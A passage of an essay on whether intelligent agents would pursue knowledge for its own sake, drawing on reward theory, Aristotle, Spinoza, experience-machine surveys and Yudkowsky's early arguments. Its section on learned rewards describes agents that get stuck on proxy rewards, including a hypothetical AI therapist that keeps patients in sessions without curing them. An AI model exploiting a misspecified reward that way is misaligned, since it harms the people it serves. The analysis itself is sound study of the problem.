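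The hypothesis is about how someone can describe a goal, so it does not imply that the agent wants the numbers themselves. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses. On this account, reward stands for what the agent already prefers, so there is no further purpose behind it for the agent to discover.

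Bowling and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis holds. They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from standard utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
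- Independence: this agent also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however someone has weighted the coin.
- Continuity: for some weighting of the coin, the agent finds a toss between an apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, limits how an agent's preference between two possible futures can change when the same experience comes before both. The preference can change in strength or disappear, but it can't reverse. The factor by which its strength changes can depend only on that earlier experience.

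Some natural goals break these conditions. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose the animal wants as much food as possible with at most a 10 per cent risk of death. It prefers a safe patch with 2 units of food to a dangerous one with 10 units and a 20 per cent risk, which is over budget. Now suppose it first tosses a fair coin and stays safely at home, with no food, on heads. Choosing the safe patch on tails gives it 1 unit on average overall, while choosing the dangerous patch gives it 5 units and an overall risk of 10 per cent, which is within budget. The animal now prefers the dangerous patch, which violates independence. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single reward of this kind can express certain tasks that have several objectives, call for caution about risk, or depend on what is possible as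 well as on what happens.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that reward can encode a goal only if the goal involves no incomparable values. This condition, called completeness, would be demanding for an agent that wanted understanding, because the agent would have to rank any gain in understanding the tides against any gain in understanding the history of the Comanche.

Learning also conflicts with the fifth condition. An agent might prefer reading a physics book to reading a history book, but prefer the history book if it has just read the physics one. Such a preference depends on earlier experience, so no reward based only on the latest observation can express it. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are still enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. Each step's reward is then how much that step raises the utility of the history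 so far, though computing it may require a complete memory of that history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) likewise extends AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent, to utility functions over whole histories.

### When a machine mistakes means for ends

Many AI systems learn their reward function from people's choices instead of having a designer write it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this can go wrong. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

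Marklund and colleagues study the consequences in a model with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the human's reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

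With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs 102 steps on average to complete the circuit and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value (the reward to expect from there onwards). Its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's because the agent has finished its long wait and is about to collect 20.

Suppose the learned reward function is 90 per cent true reward and 10 per cent value, with the common state's value set to zero. The intermediate state then gets a learned reward of about 0.96. An agent that stays there earns 0.96 per step by this measure, compared with about 0.21 for completing the circuit, so it stays permanently. The human gets −1 per step, the worst possible result in the model. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this result if M is large enough and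 ε small enough.

They also show that a common method of learning rewards can produce much more than a slight mixture. The method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes they choose the clip with more reward. But people also consider where each clip is heading. If they choose by reward plus the value of the final state, and the method compares single steps that together link all the states, then with unlimited data it learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. In the three-state model, M then needs to be only slightly above 1 for the agent to get stuck when ε is small.

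The theorem about slight mixing covers only this small model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for most real systems. They do point to a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and never builds up to the longer periods that would cure the patient and end the sessions.

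A system could easily make this mistake about knowledge, because people so often want knowledge as a means. For example, a system might learn from the choices of a medical student who reads all day in order to treat patients later. It might learn to reward reading itself, and go on reading indefinitely without ever treating anyone. Evolution may have produced human curiosity in a similar way. Marklund and colleagues cite research showing that evolved reward functions often reward means as well as ends, because this makes learning faster.

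The system would then have knowledge as a terminal goal, but only because it had mistaken a proxy for the student's real goal. If it later learned that she had only wanted to cure people, it would have no reason to stop reading unless its designers had also made it care about what she wanted.

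## Have philosophers shown that understanding is the final end of a rational mind?

A machine might come to want knowledge by mistaking someone else's means for an end. Some philosophers have argued that wanting understanding for its own sake is no mistake, because understanding is the proper end of any mind that can reason. If they are right, a self-improving agent might give up its other goals once it recognized this.

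Proving that understanding is good in itself would not show that it is the final end of a rational mind, because it could be good in itself even if nobody cared about it. To predict what a self-improving agent will do, we would need to know that any rational agent is moved to seek understanding. Only this stronger claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence can be combined with more or less any terminal goal.

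### Aristotle on contemplation

In *Book 10* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the happiest life for a human being is a life of contemplation. He mainly has in mind thinking about truths one already grasps, since he expects people who have attained knowledge to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it. His contemplator is therefore not a curious agent. He gives several reasons for ranking contemplation above other activities:

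- It exercises the best part of us, the understanding, on the best things that anyone can know.
- People can keep it up more continuously than any action, and its pleasures are unusually pure and stable.
- It is the most self-sufficient activity. A just person needs other people to treat justly, but a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues.
- It is the only activity that people seem to love purely for its own sake, because nothing comes of it except the contemplating. Soldiers fight to obtain peace, and politicians act to gain power, reputation or happiness.

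Bostrom's machine that counts the sand on Boracay would also do well on some of these tests, since it can count without a break, needs no companions, and has no further purpose in counting. So self-sufficiency and the lack of a further purpose cannot by themselves make contemplation the highest activity. Aristotle also needs his claim that the understanding is the best part of a person and deals with the best objects.

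Aristotle supports this with an idea about function. He opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that every pursuit seems to aim at some good, as medicine aims at health and shipbuilding at a vessel. Later in Book 1, he asks whether human beings have a function, as flute players and sculptors do, and answers that it is to use reason well. In Book 10 he applies the same idea to contemplation, arguing that what is proper to each thing is best and most pleasant for it, and that understanding is "most of all what a human being is".

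This argument is about what is best for human beings. By the same principle, the best existence for a chess program might be one spent winning at chess.

A defender could reply that Aristotle does not limit contemplation to humans. He thinks people can live a contemplative life only because there is something divine in them. He adds that the gods are always happy, that happiness extends just as far as contemplation does, and that other animals have neither. Humans need health and other external goods to contemplate, so a machine that doesn't need food or health might be closer to the gods than we are.

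But this reply works only if the machine is, above all, its understanding. Aristotle calls understanding the authoritative part of a person. The kind of agent Bostrom describes uses its understanding to predict what each action would lead to, and its utility function determines which action it takes. If any part of such an agent has authority over the rest, it is the utility function.

### Spinoza's argument from self-preservation

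The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza offered something closer to a proof. He set out his *Ethics*, which Edwin Curley translates in *A Spinoza Reader*, like a geometry textbook, deriving each proposition from definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. The argument that leads to proposition 26 of Part IV runs roughly as follows:

1. Each thing strives to persist in its own being, and this striving is the thing's essence.
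2. Nobody strives to persist for the sake of anything else.
3. Reason is nothing but the mind insofar as it understands clearly and distinctly.
4. So the striving of a mind, insofar as it reasons, is a striving to understand.
5. Since nobody strives to persist for the sake of anything else, such a mind does not seek understanding for the sake of anything else.
6. So the mind, insofar as it reasons, judges nothing useful to itself except what leads to understanding.

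Spinoza defines "good" as what we certainly know to be useful to us. In Proposition 27, he argues that we are certain of things only insofar as we reason, so the only things we know for certain to be good are those that really lead to understanding. In Proposition 28, he says the greatest thing we can understand is God, an absolutely infinite being without which nothing else can exist or be conceived. Spinoza equates God with Nature, so this knowledge is closer to seeing how the whole world fits together than to religious devotion.

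The first two steps resemble Bostrom's prediction that most agents will try to preserve themselves, but Bostrom treats survival as an instrumental goal. On his account, an agent that could achieve its terminal goal only by destroying itself would do so. Spinoza thinks nothing could destroy itself from its own nature. He argues that people who kill themselves do so because of external causes, as when someone twists a man's sword hand and forces the blade into his heart.

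Eurisko, the program that Lenat often found "dead" in the morning, seems to be a counterexample, since it stopped because of a standard it had generated itself. Spinoza could answer that the cause was ultimately external, because Lenat wrote the program. But people also give a machine its ability to reason, so this answer would imply that reasoning isn't part of the machine's nature either.

The phrase "insofar as it reasons" causes a bigger problem. A goalkeeper, insofar as she keeps goal, strives only to keep the ball out of the net. It doesn't follow that she cares about nothing else, or that she would keep goal forever if she could. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips has to understand steel to make them. While it studies steel, it succeeds only by understanding, but it may stop studying once it knows enough.

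Spinoza would say that these other desires come from outside the mind, while the desire to understand comes from the mind itself. Lin explains that Spinoza distrusts love of external goods because keeping them depends on fortune, which makes the lover insecure and anxious. On this view, insofar as we are rational, we love only intellectual perfection. This gives someone who wants to be calm a good reason to pursue understanding, but a machine that wants paperclips need not care about being calm, and it can stockpile steel if its supply is insecure.

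The answer depends largely on what "rational" means. An agent could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense without aiming at understanding, which Spinoza treats as part of reason. If "rational" includes that aim, rational minds seek understanding by definition, but we still have no idea how many capable machines would be rational in this sense.

### Would rational minds agree with one another?

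Spinoza goes on to argue that people who live by reason will get along. He thinks people come into conflict because of their passions. Paul may hate Peter because Peter alone possesses something that Paul also loves. Understanding doesn't have this problem, since Peter can understand the tides without leaving any less for Paul to understand. Proposition 35 states that people always agree in nature insofar as they live by reason, and proposition 36 that their greatest good is common to all of them. Proposition 37 concludes that anyone who seeks this good will want it for other people too, and will want it more the better they know God. Some people now similarly claim that an AI devoted to understanding would be good for humans.

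In his main proof of proposition 37, Spinoza argues that nothing is more useful to a human being than another human being who lives by reason, so each of us has a motive to help others reason. A machine that had nothing to gain from people would lack this motive. His second proof relies on the observation that people love something more steadily when they see others loving it. This may be true of humans, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of every mind.

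He then says in a scholium, or explanatory note, how far this goodwill extends. He accepts that animals have sensations, but he denies that this prevents us from considering our own advantage and using them "at our pleasure". His reason is that animals do not agree in nature with us and their emotions differ from ours. He adds that each being's right extends as far as its virtue, or power, so humans have a far greater right against animals than animals have against humans. He attributes the law against killing animals to superstition and "unmanly compassion".

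A machine could apply the same reasoning to us. If its nature differed from ours as much as ours differs from a cow's, it could accept that we feel pain and still treat us however it found convenient. Its right to do so, in Spinoza's sense, would grow with its power.

A defender of Spinoza could reply that humans, unlike cows in his view, can reason, and so share something important with a rational machine. But Spinoza says people agree only insofar as they live by reason, and he admits that they rarely do. His proof of proposition 35 also relies on a shared human nature. It argues that reason leads each person to do what is good for human nature, and therefore good for every other person. Reason might lead a machine to do what is good for machines, and the proof does not show that this would be good for people. Knowledge may be shareable, but the means of getting it often are not, since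 two astronomers cannot point the same telescope at different stars at the same time.

### Is knowledge good only for the pleasure it brings?

Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure is good for us for its own sake. They can accept most of what Aristotle says about contemplation, including his praise of its pleasures, and conclude that contemplation is good because of those pleasures. In their view, any other value knowledge has comes from its uses, as when knowing about an allergy saves someone's life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the similar example of a Nobel Prize, which on such a view improves the winner's life only through its effects, such as the pleasure it causes.

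Understanding and pleasure often come together, but Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described a case that separates them. He imagined a device that could give a person any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate the person's brain so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached. The person would choose their experiences from a large library and, once inside, would not know that none of it was happening.

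Nozick thought we would not use the machine, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

In 1989, Nozick added the example of a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his art and his family loves him, when all of them are pretending. Few of us would want this life for our children. Nozick concluded that we value an actual connection with reality, not only true beliefs. If he is right, a list of facts planted in a person's brain might not give them everything they want from knowledge.

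Hedonists have a reply to this as well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Silverstein argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The encyclopedia's objection is that people who refuse the machine seem to be choosing less pleasure, so his theory has to assume that they unconsciously desire pleasure. Silverstein's argument also concerns where the desire to stay in touch with reality came from, and people may now want the truth for its own sake even if pleasure taught them to want it.

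The experience machine thought experiment does not prove that reality is valuable, because people can want things that have no value. The encyclopedia therefore presents Nozick's case as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is valuable. This inference is only as strong as the evidence that people refuse the machine for the reason Nozick gave.

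### What happens when people are asked?

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) put the 1974 scenario to first-year university students, and 66 of 79 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. Philosophers gave similar answers in a 2020 survey. Of 1,642 respondents, 77 per cent would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*).

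Some of these refusals may reflect status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and to say whether they wanted to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco.

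De Brigard tested only 24 students on each version, and avoiding prison is a good reason to stay in the machine, whatever one thinks about reality. The Monaco result is more interesting because half of the students said they would give up both wealth and reality to keep the life they knew.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. About 55 per cent of the students thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

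Status quo bias explains only part of the change. In the slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), rewriting the story to reduce irrelevant factors moved the result by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger moved it by 12, and balancing the stranger's past between machine and reality by another 12. Irrelevant factors mattered in the original version, since about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine had rejected some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

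Philosophers make such mistakes too, as Löhr found in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, among participants in his study who chose reality, imaginative failures affected 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions of the story.

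Many people may also refuse the machine because they don't want to leave their friends and family. In an online survey of 140 Americans, Weijers found that 42 per cent thought they should accept a permanent place in a single-person machine. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could never be contacted again. Of these, 68 per cent thought they should accept, although the companions they would meet inside would be simulations. Much of people's apparent attachment to reality therefore seems to come from caring about particular people.

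Rowland objects that the machine in Weijers's story about Boris offers a much more enjoyable life, so someone who values reality for its own sake might still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

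The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this and replied that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that people give up no pleasure by choosing the real life in this version. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should therefore choose it, in case reality matters too. The result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

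Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used the experiments to deny any widespread intuition against their view. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still points to status quo bias and risk aversion, and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

Rowland's explanation fits the numbers better. People overwhelmingly choose reality when it would not make them less happy, and divide about evenly when the machine is far more enjoyable. An experiment by Hindriks and Douven also supports his explanation. When they replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing how they perceive the world, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. This is what we would expect if many people refuse the machine because it would cut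 them off from the world, though some may have accepted the pill because it is more familiar than a tank.

But contact with reality is a broader goal than understanding. Nozick says we want to explore reality and also to respond to it, change it and share it with other people. Someone with no interest in physics could refuse the experience machine because they want to raise real children.

The people who would enter the machine are possible counterexamples to the claim that every rational agent seeks the truth for its own sake. In a LessWrong discussion titled *contact with reality*, one commenter says they would stay in a simulated world because they value truth "only instrumentally". This person could be wrong about their own motives, and so could the 13 per cent of philosophers who would enter the machine. But anyone who calls all of them irrational needs an argument that they have made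 a mistake, and it isn't enough that most people disagree with them.

### From being good to being motivating

Aristotle and Nozick try to show that something is good for people, and neither claims that every mind will pursue it. Aristotle says it would be strange to choose a life other than that of one's own understanding, but he doesn't say it would be impossible. He also urges his readers to "strain every nerve" to live by the best thing in them, which they would hardly need to be told if reason moved them automatically.

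Nozick claims that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. Perhaps humans can recognise what matters and come to want it. But if the connection would matter even to someone who did not desire it, then we can at least conceive of such a person, and also of a machine that does not desire it.

Spinoza tries to connect goodness with motivation. In Proposition 19 he argues that everyone necessarily wants what they judge to be good, because the judgement is itself a feeling of joy. But he also holds, in Part III, that we judge things good because we strive for them, not the other way round. On this account, a machine that strives to count sand will judge counting sand to be good. Spinoza can avoid this result only by showing that every mind's own striving is for understanding, which again depends on his claim about the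 mind "insofar as it reasons".

Spinoza also admits that knowing what is good often fails to move people. According to proposition 14, such knowledge can restrain an emotion only by being a stronger emotion itself, not by being true. The desires it produces can easily lose to the pleasures of the moment. He quotes Ovid's Medea, who says, "I see and approve the better, but follow the worse".

A self-improving agent could do better than Medea, since it could delete the impulses that distract it. But it would first have to want to delete them, and which impulses it considered distractions would depend on what it wanted most. If curiosity distracted the sand-counting machine from counting, for example, the machine might delete it.

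Suppose this machine reads Aristotle and becomes convinced that understanding is good in itself. The new belief could help it predict what philosophers will say, but it would change what the machine does only if the machine already wanted to do what is good, or if believing that something is good necessarily brings some motivation with it. Some philosophers, known as motivational internalists, think that anyone who sincerely judges something good must be at least slightly moved to pursue it. They would have to say that a machine that went on counting sand, unmoved, had not really judged understanding to be good. They may be right about what such a judgement involves, but that would not change the machine's behaviour.

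## Can an agent that starts with no goals reason its way to seeking knowledge?

The sand-counting machine can ignore Aristotle because it already has another goal, but a machine that started with no goals would lack that reason. As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky argued that such a machine would reason its way to a goal, and that its first goal would be to find out what is worth wanting. If he was right, reasoning alone would lead the machine to seek knowledge, whatever its builders had intended.

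Yudkowsky wanted to start from nothing because he distrusted the values that evolution had given him. In January 1999, he wrote on a mailing list, "I want a chain of logic leading right back to a blank slate."

### The interim meaning of life

Yudkowsky first set out the argument in full in a message of 14 December 1996. He imagined a mind that reasons perfectly and gives no goal any value in advance, and asked whether it would ever correctly give a goal a positive value. His answer has four steps:

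1. The mind starts with no valued goals.
2. Suppose that some goal, as yet unknown, does have positive value.
3. Finding out what that goal is would be a step towards achieving it.
4. So finding out has positive value too, and the mind acquires an interim goal: "Find out what the Meaning of Life is."

The goal is interim because it depends on the supposition in step 2. On this account, the real meaning of life would be a goal of positive value whose justification contained no suppositions.

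A month earlier, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) had announced a different interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By the Singularity he meant the point when minds smarter than ours begin to create still smarter ones. In December 1998, he connected the two (Yudkowsky, 1998). He did not think he had "the vaguest idea" what life was for, but he thought a superintelligence could work it out, and he saw no other way to find out. Building a superintelligence therefore became a step towards the unknown goal.

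The 1998 version also explains why the mind may rely on the supposition in step 2. If no goal has value, every choice is worth zero, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. The mind can therefore act as if some goal has value without proving it.

Yudkowsky (1999) brought the argument to a wider audience in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he updated in 2000. He wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors", and that an AI with a blank-slate goal system could reason its way to a goal of nonzero value.

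### The expected value of looking for a goal

For example, let p be the probability that anything has objective value, and suppose the only candidate is complexity in the world. If anything has value, complexity is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent can increase complexity, reduce it, or first investigate which is right, using a method that gives the correct answer 90 per cent of the time.

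| Choice | If complexity is good | If complexity is bad | If nothing has value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase complexity now | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce complexity now | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate, then act | 0.8 on average | 0.8 on average | 0 | 0.8p |

Investigating scores 0.8 in the first two columns because the agent gains 1 nine times out of ten and loses 1 the rest of the time. The size of p doesn't affect the ranking, because p multiplies every option's score. Even if p is one in a thousand, 0.8p is more than zero.

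This is an ordinary value-of-information calculation, except that the agent is uncertain about what matters. The arithmetic is correct, but a blank-slate agent could not supply the numbers. If its method of investigation were right only half the time, investigating would also score zero, so the agent needs a method it has some reason to trust. It also has to care about the scores, which measure objective value. Adding them up assumes that the agent's own utility function counts whatever turns out to be objectively valuable.

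Bostrom raised another problem in February 1999. If we know nothing about objective values, it might be terrible for anyone to look for them. Suppose that, if anything has value, there is a 1 per cent chance that the search itself scores −100. This lowers the expected value of investigating by p, which is more than the 0.8p that investigating would otherwise gain. An equal chance that the search scores +100 would cancel the loss, but the agent would need a reason to consider the two equally likely. Assuming that every goal has an equally likely opposite is already a prior, and the agent cannot derive one from ignorance alone.

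Two days before Bostrom's message, Yudkowsky had denied that the agent should regard all goals as equally likely to be good. He compared choices to a heat engine, which needs a difference in temperature to run, and said that joy was more likely to be good than pain. But if joy has a 60 per cent chance of being good and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, spreading joy without investigating first has an expected value of 0.2p. Investigating could still be better, but it would no longer be the only choice with an expected value above zero. A blank slate also wouldn't contain the belief that joy is probably good, though a person might bring that belief to the question.

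### Why would the agent care about the answer?

Bostrom's other objection was that an agent is rational if it maximises expected utility as defined by its present preferences. Someone who most wants to play the video game *Duke Nukem*, and has considered the long-term consequences, is rational to play it. They have no obligation to spend their life looking for objective values.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" leave out the possibility that a goal has value to one agent and to nobody else. This changes the calculation for the *Duke Nukem* player, because the possibility that nothing has objective value no longer cancels out. Suppose an evening's play is worth 1 to them whether or not anything has objective value, and they measure both kinds of value on the same scale. Investigating is worth only 0.8p, so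 they should play.

A blank-slate agent has no private goals, so Fabulich's objection does not apply to it. But it does not want to do what is objectively valuable either. The first assumption Yudkowsky listed in 1998 was that moral questions have answers that do not depend on the observer. He defended acting on this assumption by saying that if it were false, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if it were true. That is a good reason for someone with that desire, but a blank-slate agent has no desires, so it cannot use the same defense.

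An agent with no goals therefore has no reason to begin the calculation, or to act on the result if it does perform it. A programmer could make the machine perform the calculation and choose the option with the highest score. But the machine would then start with a goal, which is to do whatever is objectively valuable.

In a February 1999 reply, Yudkowsky accepted that the AI would need some knowledge and some general heuristics, such as the rule that thinking about a goal is a useful step towards it. He expected almost any AI that could reason about itself to have or form such rules and apply them to the unknown goal.

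An AI would probably learn that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, but it could learn this without wanting to achieve anything, just as a machine could know that studying openings helps people win at chess without having any inclination to play. Something has to turn its conclusions about value into action. Yudkowsky described a design in 2000 in which thinking that a goal's value ought to be 37 is equivalent to having a goal with a value of 37. Someone could build a machine that way, but they could also build one that writes "collecting stamps has a value of 37" in its memory without ever acting on it.

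Yudkowsky went further in another message of February 1999, arguing that goals are unnecessary because an AI can make choices using its knowledge and heuristics. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour is purposeful and so requires a goal. His example was a military commander who feels no emotion but still has to know that the aim is to defeat the enemy. Yudkowsky may be right that an AI could work without a component labelled "goal", but it would still need some way to choose between actions, and whether it looked for the meaning of life would depend on how it chose.

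### Yudkowsky's refutation

Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument. His essay *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) describes his earlier belief that even a mind with nothing built in, a "ghost of perfect emptiness", would see that it ought to think about morality. He had come to believe that the mistake lay in the word "think".

Thinking means running some particular computation. To choose one, the ghost would have to believe that it was more likely to answer its question than tossing a coin, and it would have to know how to interpret the output. A mind that knows nothing about morality has no grounds for trusting any method of investigation more than the coin, or for interpreting the result one way rather than another.

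The ghost can't solve the problem by building a cleverer successor either. It would need to know which successor was likely to find the answer, or at least which method would identify such a successor, and so on without end. Yudkowsky quotes Marcello Herreshoff as saying that people run a program only when they don't know its output but do know something important about that output. When Yudkowsky was younger, he hoped a superintelligence would output morality, but he had no idea what would make an output count as morality.

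He also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems of computer science, which show, roughly, that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Some methods work better than others in practice because real problems are not spread so evenly. But an agent can take advantage of this only if it knows something about the problem it faces.

Scientists can doubt any theory and still make progress because they have some idea of what would count as evidence against it. They can also improve their idea of evidence, for example by learning the mathematical case for Bayesian probability, but only because they already respond to arguments of that kind. Yudkowsky argues that without any such starting point, a mind that wonders what is right is no better off than one that wonders what is "wakalixes", a made-up word with no meaning.

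The related essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* makes the more general claim that for any mind that accepts an argument, someone could build a very similar one that rejects it. For instance, they could add a mechanism that sets the relevant transistor to the opposite voltage at the crucial moment. Whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how that mind processes arguments, so two machines could read the interim-goal argument and only one might start searching.

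Yudkowsky's own solution was to start with whatever the human brain already recognises as right and revise it from there. But he asks why, if we allow that, we shouldn't also start with the belief that joy is better than sorrow. This undermines the special place that the 1996 argument gave to knowledge. An agent with enough built in to recognise the right answer may well have enough to value other things too, and it can pursue them before it has found the meaning of life.

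One reader of the essay objected that moral intuitions we get from our DNA are just as arbitrary as a commandment found on a stone tablet. This is a serious challenge to Yudkowsky's later view of morality, but it doesn't repair the earlier argument, because an agent that starts with no goals has neither intuitions nor commandments to reason from.

### Learning a goal that is too complicated to program

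Yudkowsky had expected machines that did start with goals to end up with the same goals as the blank slate. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he predicted that as a machine's intelligence grew, goals it could justify by reasoning would displace arbitrary ones. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is a point beyond which this becomes certain, at least for AIs that humans could design. Bostrom replied that people revise their less fundamental values in the light of more fundamental ones, but do not deliberately change the most fundamental. Yudkowsky answered that people do so whenever they change religion. But converts may have wanted all along to live as God wishes, and changed their minds only about what God wishes.

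This is Hume's dilemma again. Petersen's answer to it, that a machine can fill in a vague goal by seeking coherence, is part of a larger argument about ethics. The larger argument is more modest than Yudkowsky's, because it starts with a machine that already has a rough goal. It runs as follows:

1. A goal of any complexity involves too many details for programmers to specify in advance.
2. A superintelligence with such a goal must therefore learn the details, which involves reasoning about what its goal is.
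3. The coherence it seeks includes coherence over time.
4. Software can be copied and altered so easily that there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor with the same goals.
5. There is also no sharp line between the machine and its predecessors, including the people who designed it, so their goals help to determine its own.
6. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, and this is close to ethical reasoning.

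Petersen supports the third step with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Her character, Hortense, schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she must plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is hardly one agent, and that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

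His paperclip maximiser would also cooperate with its past. It could work out why its designers wanted paperclips. It would then make useful ones instead of turning its designers into raw material.

The fifth step, which Petersen describes as his own addition, is the weakest. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, since this makes those goals more likely to be achieved, but it has no matching reason to adopt its predecessors' goals where they differ from its own. Petersen answers that a machine still working out what it wants has no settled goals that could conflict with its designers'. This is plausible for a machine like the question-answering system that was unsure what its designer meant, but that system cared about its designer's wishes because someone had built it to. A machine built without that concern might decide what counts as a paperclip by choosing the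 definition that was easiest to satisfy.

An agent can also become coherent without becoming ethical. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen hopes that believing there are no sharp lines between agents will lead a coherent agent to ethics. But a Caligula who came to believe this could keep his goal and stop exempting himself from the suffering.

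Petersen estimates that there is about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". His argument has six steps, and multiplying their probabilities gives roughly this figure if each has an 82 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The argument does not cover the simple goals he sets aside, which might include making as many paperclips as possible to the programmers' exact specification of alloy, shape and size.

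Petersen explains better than Yudkowsky why an intelligent machine might examine its own goals, because Petersen's machine starts with goals to examine. But the argument does not lead to a machine whose terminal goal is understanding. The paperclip maximiser would still make paperclips after studying metallurgy and human psychology to find out what sort to make.

### What would happen when the search ended?

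Even if Yudkowsky's argument worked, his machine would also want knowledge only as a means. He expected AIs to follow interim goals up to some unknown point and then act on a goal they knew to be valuable, which could be almost anything. In January 1999, he suggested it might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy", in which case a machine that discovered this would have a reason to make such knots. In *Singularity Analysis*, he had named the experience of pleasure as probably the most plausible candidate. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a self-improving mind would give up pleasure for understanding, because the mind might study the question for years and conclude that pleasure is the valuable goal.

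The machine might also become certain that no goal has any value. Yudkowsky thought the interim goal system would then collapse and the machine would become inactive. He gave this a moderate probability.

The machine could stop searching well before it was certain of anything. Suppose it becomes 99 per cent confident that complexity is good. If it acts on this, its expected score is 0.98, and perfect knowledge would raise that to only 1. Once the effort of further investigation would lower the score by more than 0.02, it should stop investigating and start increasing complexity. Until then, it would seek only knowledge that might help answer its question.

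A self-improving machine could lose its interim goal by accident. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined two AIs that redesign their own goal systems. One starts with the goal of maximising joy, which he supposed Bostrom would have given it, and the other has only interim goals. He thought the second was more likely to keep its goals because it could reconstruct them from the rest of its knowledge. But it would shut down if it failed to translate the reasoning behind them into the new system before making the change.

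## Can the pursuit of knowledge be defined precisely enough to serve as a goal?

An agent with no goals cannot reason its way to wanting knowledge, but a designer could give it that goal directly. The designer would need a utility function that scores how much the agent learns. Laurent Orseau set out to write one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), for an agent that would explore its whole world as well as possible without a teacher to give it rewards.

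### How the ideal agent learns and acts

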